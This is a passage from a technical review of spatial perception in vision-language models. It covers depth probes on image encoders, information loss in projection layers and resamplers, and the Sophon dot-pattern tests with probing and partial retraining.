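After training on layer 41 alone, the last layer did well on depth, detection and region labelling but not on tracking. Training on SAM alone improved tracking and made everything else worse. Training on both reduced the last layer's depth error from 0.309 to 0.275 metres and raised its tracking score from 42.8 to 61.5. The useful depth features evidently came from the encoder, and SAM contributed object outlines. Layer 39 of the original encoder still had a lower depth error than any layer of the aligned one, so alignment mostly moved depth information to the last layer without adding to it.

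### Depth scores in 2026

Encoders that learn only from captions look much worse with a linear readout. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, compared several encoders on NYUv2 with a linear probe.

| Encoder | Learned from | Depth error (metres) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-L | Captions | 0.553 |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions and text-free losses | 0.466 |
| DINOv2 (largest) | Images only | 0.372 |
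| DINOv3 ViT-L | Images only | 0.352 |
| TIPSv2 ViT-L | Captions and text-free losses | 0.339 |
| TIPSv2 (largest) | Captions and text-free losses | 0.334 |

*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison, in which DINOv2 again has an error of 0.372. The error is 0.309 for the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3, and for Perception Encoder it is 0.590 before spatial alignment and 0.362 after. The 0.590 is far above the 0.309 that Bolya and colleagues got from Perception Encoder's last layer with a DPT head. If Fu, Tan and colleagues used a linear readout, as seems likely, the encoder's output before alignment still contains a good deal of information about depth, but extracting it takes a more capable decoder.

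The encoders in these tables differ in their training images as well as their use of captions, so captions may not explain the differences in geometry. Fu and colleagues' own text-free encoder, LingBot-Vision, had a lower depth error than DINOv3. They collected its training images partly by searching the web for pictures similar to those in existing datasets, including NYUv2, a procedure they modelled on DINOv2's. An encoder that has seen many rooms like the ones in the test has an advantage unrelated to captions. Leaving out text also doesn't guarantee good depth features. Web-DINO, a text-free encoder with seven billion parameters, had an error of 0.466 in their comparison.

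Cao and colleagues ran a cleaner test. They trained a CLIP model from scratch, then trained the same architecture on the same data with an additional loss that uses no text. For this loss, they hid patches of each picture and trained the encoder to predict the features that a slowly updated copy of itself computed for those patches from the intact picture. Plain CLIP had a depth error of 0.571 metres. The additional loss reduced the error to 0.458 metres, and applying it to the visible patches as well reduced the error to 0.434. All three models were trained with captions, so captions don't prevent an encoder from learning about depth. CLIP's loss alone doesn't seem to push the encoder to make each patch feature informative.

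Hiding the patches is essential to this. In a related model, the depth error was 0.418 with 75% of the patches hidden, 0.438 with half hidden and 0.513 with none hidden. Better captions also helped, though much less. Adding longer machine-written descriptions, which mention details such as an animal's pose, lowered a larger model's error from 0.369 to 0.354.

The encoder's prediction target also matters. Fu and colleagues' text-free encoder had an error of 0.474. When they also trained it to predict the position and direction of edges in the hidden patches, the error fell to 0.446. When they hid the patches that contain edges but didn't train the encoder to predict the edges, the error was 0.481.

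### Why learn geometry that captions don't mention?

Perception Encoder had good depth features in its middle layers despite very little text-free training. This may be because geometry helps with recognition. A chair looks very different from the front and from behind, and a network that can separate an object's shape from the viewpoint will find it easier to recognize the chair in both views. Another possible explanation is that the information is in the pixels and nothing removes it, as in the earlier calculation where CLIP could keep the cup's side without any penalty. The architecture might also supply some depth information, because encoders mark each patch with its position in the grid, and in photographs of rooms the bottom of the picture usually shows things closer to the camera than the middle does.

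By the data processing inequality, layer 39 can't contain more information about depth than the layers before it. Yet the readout did best there, so the layers leading up to it must have made the information more usable, not just preserved it. The information becomes less usable again between layer 39 and the output, which is closer to what we would expect from the theorem about omitted properties.

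The architecture can't be the full explanation either, because Cao and colleagues' extra loss reduced the depth error by about a quarter with the same architecture. How much the architecture contributes is unknown, since Bolya and colleagues didn't test an untrained network of the same design.

The recognition account is harder to assess. Bolya and colleagues started with a standard CLIP recipe and made eight successive changes to it, training on the same 2.3 billion image-text pairs each time. They froze each version and tested it on detection. The best layer's score rose by almost 10 points in total, although the captions never changed. Gradually increasing the resolution during training helped considerably, as did heavier random cropping and colour changes. A higher final resolution and two-dimensional position codes also helped.

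Two other changes, larger batches and a new optimiser with a higher learning rate, helped the model fit the caption loss and raised its average score on six recognition tests from 75.1% to 76.9%, but didn't improve its features for detection. Better recognition therefore doesn't always bring better spatial features. The heavier cropping and colour changes, however, improved detection and raised accuracy by 2.4 points on ObjectNet, which tests recognition of objects in unusual positions and from unusual angles. This is what the recognition account predicts, but it could be a coincidence. A direct test would be to remove the depth information from the middle layers and see whether the encoder gets worse at naming objects.

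Flipping pictures horizontally at random during training may help explain why encoders trained with captions represent depth better than left and right. If the captions stay the same, the encoder learns to match a photograph and its mirror image to the same text. After such training, Perception Encoder could match pictures containing mirrored writing to their captions almost as accurately as the originals. Mirroring reverses left and right, so this training makes the pooled embedding less likely to record them. Mirroring doesn't change any object's distance from the camera, so an encoder can ignore the difference between a picture and its mirror image without losing information about depth.

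### The same images, with and without captions

Better geometry in an encoder is useful to a vision-language model only if it improves the model's answers. Liu and colleagues trained matched CLIP and DINO encoders, which offer one way to check this. Both use the fairly small ViT-B/16 architecture and were trained for 20 passes over the same images at 224 by 224 pixels. They were about equally good at ordinary recognition, with linear probes scoring 65.8% on ImageNet for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO. CLIP was much better at telling car models apart (74.7% against 54.1%), a distinction people often put into words.

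Liu and colleagues put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and tested it on VMCBench, a set of multiple-choice questions made from 20 question-answering datasets. They tested each encoder with both Vicuna, LLaVA-1.5's usual language model, and Qwen2-7B. The scores are percentages.

| Type of question | CLIP, Vicuna | DINO, Vicuna | CLIP, Qwen2 | DINO, Qwen2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 46.2 | 46.2 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
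| Reasoning | 41.2 | 41.5 | 47.7 | 47.6 |
| Documents and charts | 33.2 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 39.9 |
| Reading text in pictures | 47.5 | 40.0 | 51.4 | 47.6 |
| Average | 41.4 | 40.7 | 49.7 | 47.7 |

With Vicuna as the language model, DINO did slightly better than CLIP on some of the more visual datasets, but its lead was only 0.3 points in the reasoning category and not visible in the general category. With Qwen2, CLIP led in all four categories. The stronger language model apparently made better use of the caption-trained encoder's output, so the ranking of two encoders can depend on the language model they are paired with.

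This comparison is less informative about geometry than its design suggests. None of the four categories isolates depth or left-right position. The text-free method was also the original DINO, which lacks the loss on hidden patches that DINOv2 added. That loss reduced CLIP's depth error in Cao and colleagues' experiment and seems to matter most for depth. Its absence may explain why so little changed when Liu and colleagues removed the captions.

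### Other encoders and position codes in LLaVA

Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of encoders in *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models*. They replaced CLIP in a seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with SigLIP, SigLIP 2 or AIMv2, which was trained to predict both image patches and captions. They trained every version on LLaVA's original data.

Alam and colleagues also suspected that LLaVA loses spatial structure when it flattens the grid of patches into a sequence. In a grid 24 patches wide, the patch directly below another comes 24 places later, and ordinary position codes record only a patch's place in the sequence. They added two-dimensional codes, which give the attention mechanism each patch's row and column. The table shows scores in percent without and with these codes.

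| Encoder | MMVP | CV-Bench 2D | VSR | CountBenchQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 57.7 → 51.3 | 49.0 → 44.3 | 55.8 → 57.2 | 46.8 → 29.0 |
| SigLIP | 43.3 → 50.7 | 41.2 → 42.5 | 54.9 → 57.7 | 58.1 → 48.3 |
| SigLIP 2 | 42.7 → 48.0 | 44.2 → 41.5 | 52.7 → 56.5 | 53.2 → 40.2 |
| AIMv2 | 51.3 → 56.0 | 46.6 → 43.2 | 56.2 → 60.3 | 73.9 → 71.9 |

MMVP consists of pairs of pictures with nearly identical CLIP embeddings. CV-Bench 2D covers spatial relations and counting, while CountBenchQA tests only counting. VSR is the test of true and false spatial statements described earlier.

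Changing the encoder most clearly improved counting, where AIMv2 raised the score from 46.8% to 73.9%. On CV-Bench, Alam and colleagues' table gives the original CLIP version of LLaVA a higher score than the AIMv2 version, although they credit AIMv2 with the best result among the LLaVA versions. CLIP also did best on TopViewRS, a test with maps seen from above, and on MMVP, even though MMVP's creators chose pictures that CLIP confuses with one another. These results give little sign that replacing CLIP improves a model's grasp of layout in general.

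The position codes had a more consistent effect than Alam and colleagues' word "mixed" suggests. All four encoders improved on VSR, by 3 points on average, and all four got worse at counting and on TopViewRS. The gain on VSR fits the idea that information about rows and columns helps with spatial relations, but even the best version remained weak, given that guessing would score about 50%. The losses may have come from changing the attention mechanism of a network that had already learned to work without the new codes. Encoders like CLIP also mark each patch's position before processing it, so the features LLaVA receives already had spatial structure.

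The baseline may also be unusually weak. It scored 33.2% on GQA, a large set of questions about photographs, while LLaVA-NeXT, a later model in the same family, scored 63.8%. All the retrained versions used images of 256 by 256 pixels instead of the usual 336 by 336. In *Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch* (2026), a shorter paper with the same table of spatial results, Alam and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the effect of resolution from that of the encoder. They also haven't tried DINOv2, or probed the features at different stages to find where the spatial information is lost.

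## What the projection layer keeps and loses

The language model in LLaVA-1.5 gets all its information about a photograph from the projection layer. If that layer discards which side of the photograph a cup is on, the language model can't use that information, however well the patch features recorded it. Most projection layers seem to pass positions on, though sometimes in a form that is harder to read. The clearest signs of loss come from designs that compress a picture into a few dozen vectors.

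### Four designs and what each can lose

The simplest design is a linear map, a single matrix that multiplies every patch feature. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*. They joined a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen text-only language model and trained only the matrix between them, using captions. The encoder produced 144 vectors of 3,072 numbers, and the matrix converted each to 4,096 numbers. The combined model described pictures at least as well as a similar system whose encoder they had also trained. It was less impressive at answering questions, where it got 40.3% right with four examples in the prompt, compared with 37.0% for the language model without the pictures.

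In principle, a linear map like this loses nothing. If the matrix W has full rank and its output is at least as long as its input, the original feature z can be computed exactly from the converted vector h = Wz:

$$z=(W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top h$$

Any linear probe on the patch features therefore has an exact counterpart on the converted vectors. If w·z identifies which side the cup is on, then w′·h gives the same number, where w′ = W(WᵀW)⁻¹w.

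LLaVA-1.5's small multilayer network has a nonlinear step between two matrices. That step can map different inputs to the same output, but the network has enough dimensions to avoid this. Both this network and the original LLaVA's single matrix convert each patch separately and keep the patches in order, so the language model can still use that order to determine which part of the picture each vector came from.

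Token merging shortens the sequence. Qwen2.5-VL, a 2025 model from Alibaba, joins the features of four neighbouring patches end to end and converts them into one vector. A query-based resampler instead has a fixed number of learned vectors, called queries, and each is used to compute a weighted mixture of features from the whole picture. The output vectors no longer correspond to particular places in the picture, so position is preserved only if the vectors encode it.

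Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) give the sizes for three models in *Lost in Embeddings*:

| Model | Design | Patch features | Converted vectors | Numbers per picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA (7B) | Two-layer network | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 589,824 → 2,359,296 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | Merging by fours | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 737,280 → 516,096 |
| Idefics2 (8B) | Resampler | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 663,552 → 262,144 |

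LLaVA's layer has four times as many outputs as inputs. In Qwen2.5-VL, each group of four patches goes in as 5,120 numbers and comes out as 3,584, and a matrix of that shape would have to erase at least 1,536 independent directions. Idefics2 has one output vector for every nine patches and keeps about 40% as many numbers, so it must lose some information. The sizes don't show which information is lost, but any of these layers has room to record whether a cup is on the left or right, which takes only one bit.

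Some newer models give the language model features from more than the encoder's last layer. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) describes a small version of Qwen3-VL that has separate projection layers for layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of its encoder. This might help with depth, which is often easiest to read from intermediate layers.

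### What a resampler chooses

In *Lost in Space*, Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues (2024) tested whether resamplers keep information about where objects are. They took the resamplers from BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, two related vision-language models, and trained a linear probe on all the output vectors together. They kept the resampler frozen in one version and trained it along with the probe in the other. One task was to judge whether a description such as "top left" correctly placed an object in a 3-by-3 grid. Another was VSR, the test of true and false spatial statements. Chance is 50% on both.

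| Resampler | Grid cell, frozen | Grid cell, trained | VSR, frozen | VSR, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLIP-2 | 69.5% | 81.4% | 65.0% | 80.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 63.1% | 80.9% | 55.7% | 77.0% |

More complex probes on the frozen resamplers helped only a little. The trained versions prove that the information fits through the bottleneck, so the number of output vectors can't explain the poor results. Pantazopoulos and colleagues attribute the poor results to the original training, which did not reward the resamplers for locating objects. Training on captions does little to reward an encoder for representing which side the cup is on, and equally little to reward a projection layer for passing that information on. A resampler can therefore drop it, whereas LLaVA's layer would lose it only if training specifically removed it.

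### Two measures of loss

Li, Tang and colleagues measured what happens to the features in the three models in the table of sizes. For their first measure, they averaged each picture's vectors into one and found its k nearest neighbours in a collection of pictures, before and after projection. The overlap ratio is the share of neighbours that stay the same:

$$R(x,k)=\frac{\left|N_{\text{before}}(x,k)\cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)\right|}{k}$$

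If two of a picture's three nearest neighbours are the same afterwards, the ratio is 0.67.

For the other measure, they trained a separate network f to reconstruct the original patch features from the converted vectors C. The loss for patch i is the squared error:

$$L_i=\lVert z_i-f(C)_i\rVert^2$$

They standardised the features first, so always guessing the average would give a loss of about 1 per number.

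| Model | Overlap, bird photographs | Same species among five nearest, before → after | Reconstruction loss, COCO | Correlation of loss with caption quality, COCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA | 40% | 21.8% → 17.2% | 0.087 | −0.08 |
| Idefics2 | 39% | 30.8% → 25.3% | 0.796 | −0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 11.7% → 26.4% | 1.069 | 0.00 |

On three sets of more varied pictures, the overlap was around 50% for LLaVA and Idefics2 and around 10% for Qwen2.5-VL.

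The abstract's claim that areas of high loss "reliably predict" where models struggle is too strong. The correlations with caption quality are tiny for LLaVA and modest for Idefics2, where the loss accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank. Busy pictures may also be harder to reconstruct and to describe, which would produce a correlation even if the projection layer did not make captions worse.

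A test on photographs taken by blind and partially sighted people is more specific, because it marks the region that contains the answer. LLaVA was more often wrong when the loss was high inside that region, but less often wrong when it was high elsewhere. Idefics2 was more often wrong when the loss was high in either area. Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship between loss and wrong answers. In one example, LLaVA was asked for the fifth number in a picture and answered "18". The patches showing the correct digit, an 8, were among the ten with the highest loss. So the measure can help explain individual mistakes about fine detail, at least in two of the models. None of these tests was about spatial layout.

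### Lost or only rearranged?

A photograph's nearest neighbours can change completely without any loss of information. Suppose two numbers describe each photograph, one for which side the cup is on and one for the food. Photograph A is at (0, 0), B is at (1, 0) and C is at (0, 2), so A's nearest neighbour is B. Multiplying the first number by 4 moves B to (4, 0), and A's nearest neighbour becomes C. A's neighbourhood overlap for k = 1 is therefore zero, but dividing the first number by 4 recovers the original coordinates.

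A layer could also erase the cup's side and leave every neighbourhood intact, if the side barely affects the distances between photographs. The overlap ratio therefore can't show whether information about the side survived. Qwen2.5-VL had the lowest overlap, yet its converted vectors were much better than the originals for finding birds of the same species. The projection layer can't have added information about the species, so it must have made existing information more prominent.

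Reconstruction tests for information loss more directly, but it can only show that information was kept. LLaVA's reconstruction error of 0.087 shows that the converted vectors still determine more than 90% of the variation in the patch features. A high error could mean that the reconstruction network did badly rather than that information was lost. Li, Tang and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their own checks suggests that the choice of network affects the result. They used a simple network for LLaVA and much larger transformers for the other two models. When they tried a transformer on LLaVA, the error was about 0.23, compared with about 0.05 for the simple network on the same pictures.

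Qwen2.5-VL's figure looks especially doubtful. It was 1.069 on all five datasets, slightly worse than guessing the average. Even a random matrix that reduced 5,120 unrelated numbers to 3,584 would keep about 70% of the variation. It seems more likely that the reconstruction network failed to learn than that the projection layer destroyed all the information.

In *Analyzing Fine-Grained Alignment and Enhancing Vision Understanding in Multimodal Language Models*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use an entropy measure that has the same weakness as the overlap ratio. The entropy is high when the features vary about equally in many directions and low when a few directions dominate. It fell from 4.84 to 2.48 after a trained linear map and to 2.04 after a trained two-layer network, but hardly changed after random ones. They interpret the fall as the removal of redundant information, but an invertible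 map can also lower this entropy without losing any information, by stretching some directions and shrinking others. The result does suggest that training makes the features vary much more in a few directions than in the rest, which might lead a language model to make little use of the directions with less variation.

LLaVA's reconstruction loss is low, but the projection could still lose information about which side the cup is on, since that information may account for well under 9% of the variation in the features. Finding out whether it survives requires testing for it directly.

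### Encoder, projection and answer tested separately

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *Response Wide Shut?* They trained linear probes on the encoder's output and on the projection layer's output, then compared them with the model's written answers. For LLaVA-1.5 with a 7-billion-parameter language model, the results in percent were:

| Task | Chance | Probe on encoder | Probe after projection | Written answers |
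| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common objects | 7 | 98.0 | 97.5 | 93.6 |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 7 | 92.1 | 88.0 | 27.3 |
| Counting from one to four | 25 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 |
| Left, right, above or below | 25 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 63.0 |

For recognition and counting, the information clearly reaches the language model, but much of it goes unused. Scores on breeds and species fall about four points across the projection layer, and the written answers score another 60 points lower. Chandhok and colleagues suggest that the model had too little relevant training, because only 0.17% of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning examples concern dog breeds. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also found little loss, with probes on a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA performing less than 2% worse after projection.

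The spatial results show the opposite pattern, with weak probes and better answers. LLaVA-1.5 with a 13-billion-parameter language model answered 74.0% of the questions correctly, while probes on its encoder and projection layer stayed at about 50%. Guessing from the wording doesn't explain the answers, because a text-only language model got just 25.6% on the same questions. The probes must have missed information that was there, since later stages can't recover image information that the encoder has lost (the data processing inequality). This rules out Chandhok and colleagues' conclusion that CLIP's encoder loses the arrangement and that the later stages make up for some of the loss.

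One reason is that the probes received the average of all the patch features. Averaging discards the order of the patches, which the language model uses to work out where each one came from. Another is that the probe never receives the objects' names, the same problem as with the rotated pairs. A probe that could distinguish horizontal from vertical arrangements, but had to guess which object was which, would score 50%. The seven models in the study had probe scores that were nearly all between 47% and 51%. This matches the pooling failure in CLIP-type encoders.

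Theodoridis and colleagues show how much the averaging matters. They used a driving simulator to make pairs of pictures that differed in only one property, such as which of a truck's indicator lights was on. On their accuracy scale, 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect. When they averaged all the patches, probes on the encoders scored close to 0% for the indicators. When they averaged the left and right parts of the picture separately and gave the probe both averages, the score with the truck 5 metres away rose to about 85% for Ovis2.5 and 73% for Qwen3-VL, two recent small models. The language model could use this information too, because in its middle layers even a probe given the average of all the patches rose from roughly 10% to 90% at short distances.

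The projection layer lost little information in most of these models. Probe performance on counting dropped after the layer in Ovis2.5 and InternVL3.5 but recovered inside the language model, so the layer had only made the count harder to read. Only InternVL3.5's projection layer was a serious bottleneck, and only for the direction a pedestrian or bicycle was facing. At 20 metres or more, the encoders themselves preserved too little information to recover either the direction or the indicator light.

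*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a similar gap with charts. Probes on three models' encoders located the plotted points with 100% accuracy, but probes inside the language models did worse. These probes don't show whether the loss happened in the projection or in the language model's processing.

### Why LLaVA succeeds with an encoder that CLIP can't use

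Li, Koh and Du tried to give CLIP each of LLaVA-1.5's advantages in turn, to find out why LLaVA-1.5 can distinguish left from right when CLIP's native score can't. The table shows their results on the left/right pairs, where chance is 25%.

| Model | Pairs correct |
| --- | --- |
| CLIP | 1.9% |
| CLIP, trained further on LLaVA-1.5's data | 1.9% |
| The same, with reversed captions as wrong answers | 1.0% |
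| CLIP with patch features, trained on LLaVA-1.5's data | 9.7% |
| The same, with position codes | 22.3% |
| The same, with position codes and a stronger text encoder | 10.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 93.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 turned into a CLIP-type model, with a question | 95.1% |
| The same, without the question | 0.0% |

Training data wasn't enough. Patch features and position codes helped, but CLIP still did no better than guessing. These versions still averaged the patches into a single vector before comparing it with a caption.

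The last two rows are the most informative. Li, Koh and Du took the final vector that LLaVA-1.5 computes for a picture and trained it to match captions by cosine similarity, as CLIP does. With a question in the prompt, the model did as well as LLaVA does when it answers normally. Without one, it failed completely. So CLIP is held back by having to summarise the photograph without the question, not by comparing two vectors. LLaVA can use the question when it processes the patch features.

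The best explanation therefore combines patch features with text conditioning, in which the question affects how the model processes the picture. Patch features are necessary, since LLaVA-1.5 failed when it received only CLIP's summary vector. Training CLIP on LLaVA's data wasn't enough to make it succeed, but the researchers never removed the spatial examples from LLaVA's own training, so those examples may also be necessary.

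The advantage is also uneven. The converted model got 35.9% of the on/under pairs right and 22.5% of the front/behind pairs, which is no better than chance. Ordinary LLaVA-1.5 got about 52% of each.

### Retraining only the projection layer

If the encoder has the information and the language model could use it, a better projection layer alone should improve the answers. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*. They connected the encoder of Kimi K2.6, a vision-language model, to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. They froze both and trained only a projection layer of about 50 million parameters, mainly on questions and answers about pictures.

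On BLINK, a benchmark of visual tasks, seeing the picture raised GLM-5.2's score by 24.4 points for spatial relations and 20.2 points for relative depth, but only 4.1 points for locating objects. This projection layer converts each image patch separately, so it can't compare two places in the picture. Either Kimi's frozen encoder or the frozen language model must have made those comparisons. The encoder didn't learn from captions alone, however, so the result is only weak evidence about caption supervision.

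Lee and colleagues then trained the projection layer further on 1,000 examples of a single task at a time. Accuracy rose from 47.5% to 63.1% on locating objects, and from 26.2% to 56.4% on matching a point between two pictures. Only the projection layer had changed, so the earlier version had been limiting these abilities. Training on jigsaw puzzles transferred less well. The score on new puzzles of the same kind nearly doubled, to 81.6%, but the score on BLINK's own puzzles rose by only 6 points.

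Jiang and colleagues suggest why a projection layer might need this help. LLaVA's projection layer first learns from captions, which mostly describe a few prominent things, and the vectors for neglected regions such as the floor often end up closest to meaningless words. The researchers added a loss that pulls each patch's converted vector towards the word for the object in that patch. After the usual fine-tuning, the model was 16% better at finding the object a phrase describes and 4% better at answering questions.

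## Point clouds and mirrored images: spatial information that answers fail to use

Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answers 88.8% of BLINK's spatial questions and 93.6% of the questions about one of the two sets of What's Up photographs. Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026), in *Sophon*, tested whether this and similar models keep that ability when a picture contains no objects to recognise. When shown only red and blue dots, the models did no better than guessing, although probes could usually read the correct answer from the models' internal vectors.

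### A pattern of dots and its copy

Each Sophon picture is a grey square with grid lines and 30 to 60 blue dots. The same pattern appears in red, after one change to its position, angle or size. One question is "Which direction should the red points move to align with the blue points?", and the model has to choose "left" or "right". If every red dot is slightly to the right of its blue counterpart, the correct answer is "left". In other questions, the model has to decide whether the two patterns match, which of two pictures shows the better match, or how many degrees one pattern has turned. Some pictures place the dots along a line or on a circular grid.

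Open models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged 47% to 52%, where guessing would give about 50%. Three commercial models averaged 77% to 83%. Thirty untrained people scored 84% to 94% on seven of the eight kinds of question, and 71% on directions in the circular grid. The drop from photographs to dots is smaller for some open models than for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, scored only 40.9% and 50.5% on the two sets of What's Up photographs, where chance is 25%.

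Some of the scores near 50% came from a model repeating the same answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 questions about which way to turn a pattern. When the researchers made its choice of words more random, its answers varied more, but its accuracy rose by only 2 points on average.

The table gives scores in percent for some of the questions.

| Question | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
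| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left or right, dots on a line | 94 | 84 | 98 | 44 | 92 |
| Left or right, square grid | 87 | 80 | 82 | 49 | 82 |
| Up or down, square grid | 85 | 93 | 86 | 53 | 82 |
| Does a rotated pattern match? | 85 | 93 | 93 | 52 | 56 |
| Clockwise or counterclockwise, square grid | 52 | 47 | 46 | 49 | 48 |

The commercial models could tell when a rotated pattern was out of line with the original but were guessing which way to turn it back. Their averages of around 80% don't show this weakness.

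Gazak and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't close the gap for open models, because the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL averaged only 3.6 points more than the 7-billion one. But on the direction of a shift (the last column), the larger model did about as well as the commercial models without any special training. A larger model of the same family can therefore largely overcome whatever stops the smaller one from answering these questions.

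### What the probes could read

To find out where the smaller models go wrong, Gazak and colleagues trained linear probes on five image encoders. Using the best layer of each encoder, the probes identified the direction of the change with 83% to 85% accuracy. DINOv2, which was trained without text, did no better than CLIP or SigLIP, so caption supervision doesn't seem to be the problem here. But the position of a whole cloud of coloured dots is about the easiest spatial property for an encoder to preserve. All five encoders were trained, so we don't know how much of this information an encoder with random weights would have preserved.

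The pooled score also combines very different results. The probes were 97% to 100% accurate for shifts and changes of size, but only 57% to 78% accurate for rotation, and 57% is little better than guessing between two directions. The evidence that the information is present is therefore very strong for shifts and size, but much weaker for rotation. The encoders with the weakest rotation results may already have lost the direction, or they may represent it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

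Rotation isn't always this hard to decode. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports that three models answered at chance on one of its tasks, although linear probes on its photographs of objects recovered the rotation well above chance at every layer of the vision encoders. Photographs of solid objects offer many more cues to rotation than unconnected dots do.

Gazak and colleagues also probed the language models at the position where each one produces its answer. In four open models, the probes distinguished left from right with 80% to 86% accuracy even in the last layer. The information had therefore passed through the projection layer and the whole language model, yet the answers were still guesses, which the researchers call a readout bottleneck. The probes covered only left and right, so they establish the bottleneck for sideways shifts but not for rotation.

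The researchers also cite as evidence that when a model was wrong, its second choice was typically the correct word. This shows very little, because the question lists both words, so a model that ignored the picture would also rank them first and second.

### The same dots as a list of numbers

Gazak and colleagues tested whether the language models fail because they can't work out which way to move a pattern. They replaced the picture with a list of the dots' coordinates. On dots along a line, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy rose from 41% to 85% for the direction of the shift and from 47% to 89% for whether the patterns matched. The larger Qwen2.5-VL went from 56% to 95.8% on whether a rotated pattern matched.

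The language models evidently understand the questions and can answer them from numbers. But the list is much easier to use than the picture. The program sorted the dots by their first coordinate, and a shift along a line doesn't change their order, so the first blue dot corresponds to the first red one. If the blue list starts with 0.213 and the red list with 0.313, the model can tell from those two numbers alone that the red pattern is too far to the right. To judge whether two patterns match, it only has to check whether the lists are the same. This control can't show that the language model can make the same comparison with visual vectors, which aren't sorted or paired.

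*Where Do Vision-Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found a similar gap in a test with coloured blocks. Models were given two views of an object made of 10 to 15 blocks and had to count the blocks of each colour. People got 93.3% of the objects entirely right. Qwen3.5-27B got 3.0%, but a probe on the vectors entering its language model got 65.0%.

However, the probe had trained on 800 such objects, which gave it an advantage. When the researchers fine-tuned the language model on the same 800, its score rose to 68.6%. So most of the 62-point gap came from the probe's training on the task. The same caution applies to Sophon, where only the probes had trained on dot patterns.

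Training on counting didn't carry over to the closely related question of which colours were most common. The fine-tuned model answered correctly 35.0% of the time from the pictures and 74.2% of the time when it received its own counts as text.

### Retraining one part at a time

Gazak and colleagues next trained separate parts of each model on 1,000 dot pictures, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices to chosen layers. They call the language model's last five layers the reader and all the earlier layers the workspace.

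| Part trained | LLaVA-OneVision | Idefics3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.6% | 53.5% | 56.5% |
| Projection layer | 49.1% | 51.9% | 43.0% |
| Language model, all but the last five layers | 82.5% | 86.1% | 70.8% |

Training the workspace improved these two other models and LLaVA-NeXT about as much as training the whole language model did (96% to 102% of the improvement). In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it worked better than training the whole language model, which reached only 64.6%. Training only the last five layers gave at most 17% of the improvement and sometimes made results slightly worse.

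The researchers also trained the encoder and the language model together, then removed the resulting changes from one part at a time. Removing the changes in the workspace undid the whole improvement, while removing those in the encoder or the last five layers changed accuracy by no more than 1.4 points. This is good evidence that the improvement happens in the workspace, though the workspace is most of the language model. Attention patterns narrow the location a little. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the words of the question attend most to the picture in the middle layers, roughly layers 7 to 18 of 28.

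Retraining the projection layer clearly helped Lee and colleagues, who connected theirs to a language model about a hundred times larger. Here it didn't help, and in Qwen2.5-VL-7B it made performance worse. This fits the probe results. Information about left and right had already reached the language model, so a better projection layer had little to fix.

The failure of the last five layers is harder to explain. If a linear probe can tell left from right using the last layer with 80% accuracy, then retraining the weights that convert this layer into words should achieve about the same. In Qwen2.5-VL, it recovered only 10% to 19% of the improvement. One possible reason is that the probe had to learn a single distinction, while the retrained weights had to serve every kind of question in the training set. Until someone resolves this, the claim that the model contains the answer but doesn't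 read it out is at best a partial explanation.

### A narrow repair

After training, the models coped well with new marker shapes, new backgrounds and different numbers of dots. Most other changes caused trouble:

- Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 93.0% on square grids when it trained only on square grids, but scored 51.7% on circular ones, against 50.8% before training. It often answered questions about circular grids with words such as "left". Training on circular grids transferred better, raising its score on square ones from 55.4% to 77.6%.
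- New colours lowered accuracy by 11 to 30 points. Swapping the roles of red and blue cost three of the four models 17 to 26 points.
- Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 rotation examples left it at 51% on the direction of rotation, and made it worse at judging shifts.

Gazak and colleagues interpret fine-tuning as connecting the model's existing perception to its answers. Probe accuracy in the encoder changed by less than a point, which supports this interpretation. But if the model already had a general sense of left and right and fine-tuning only connected it to the answers, fine-tuning should help nearly as much with green and orange dots as with red and blue ones. The narrow transfer suggests that the models also had to learn how to compute the direction, and that what they learned was partly tied to the colours and grids they trained on.

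### Mirroring only the position code

The dots show that a language model can receive information about left and right and fail to use it. On ordinary photographs, the better open models do use it. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested which part of the system their answers depend on.

Apart from the position code that marks a patch's row and column, an encoder treats the patch in nearly the same way wherever it lies. Cui and colleagues left every pixel in place and reversed only the column numbers. In a grid W columns wide, the patch in column w received the code for column

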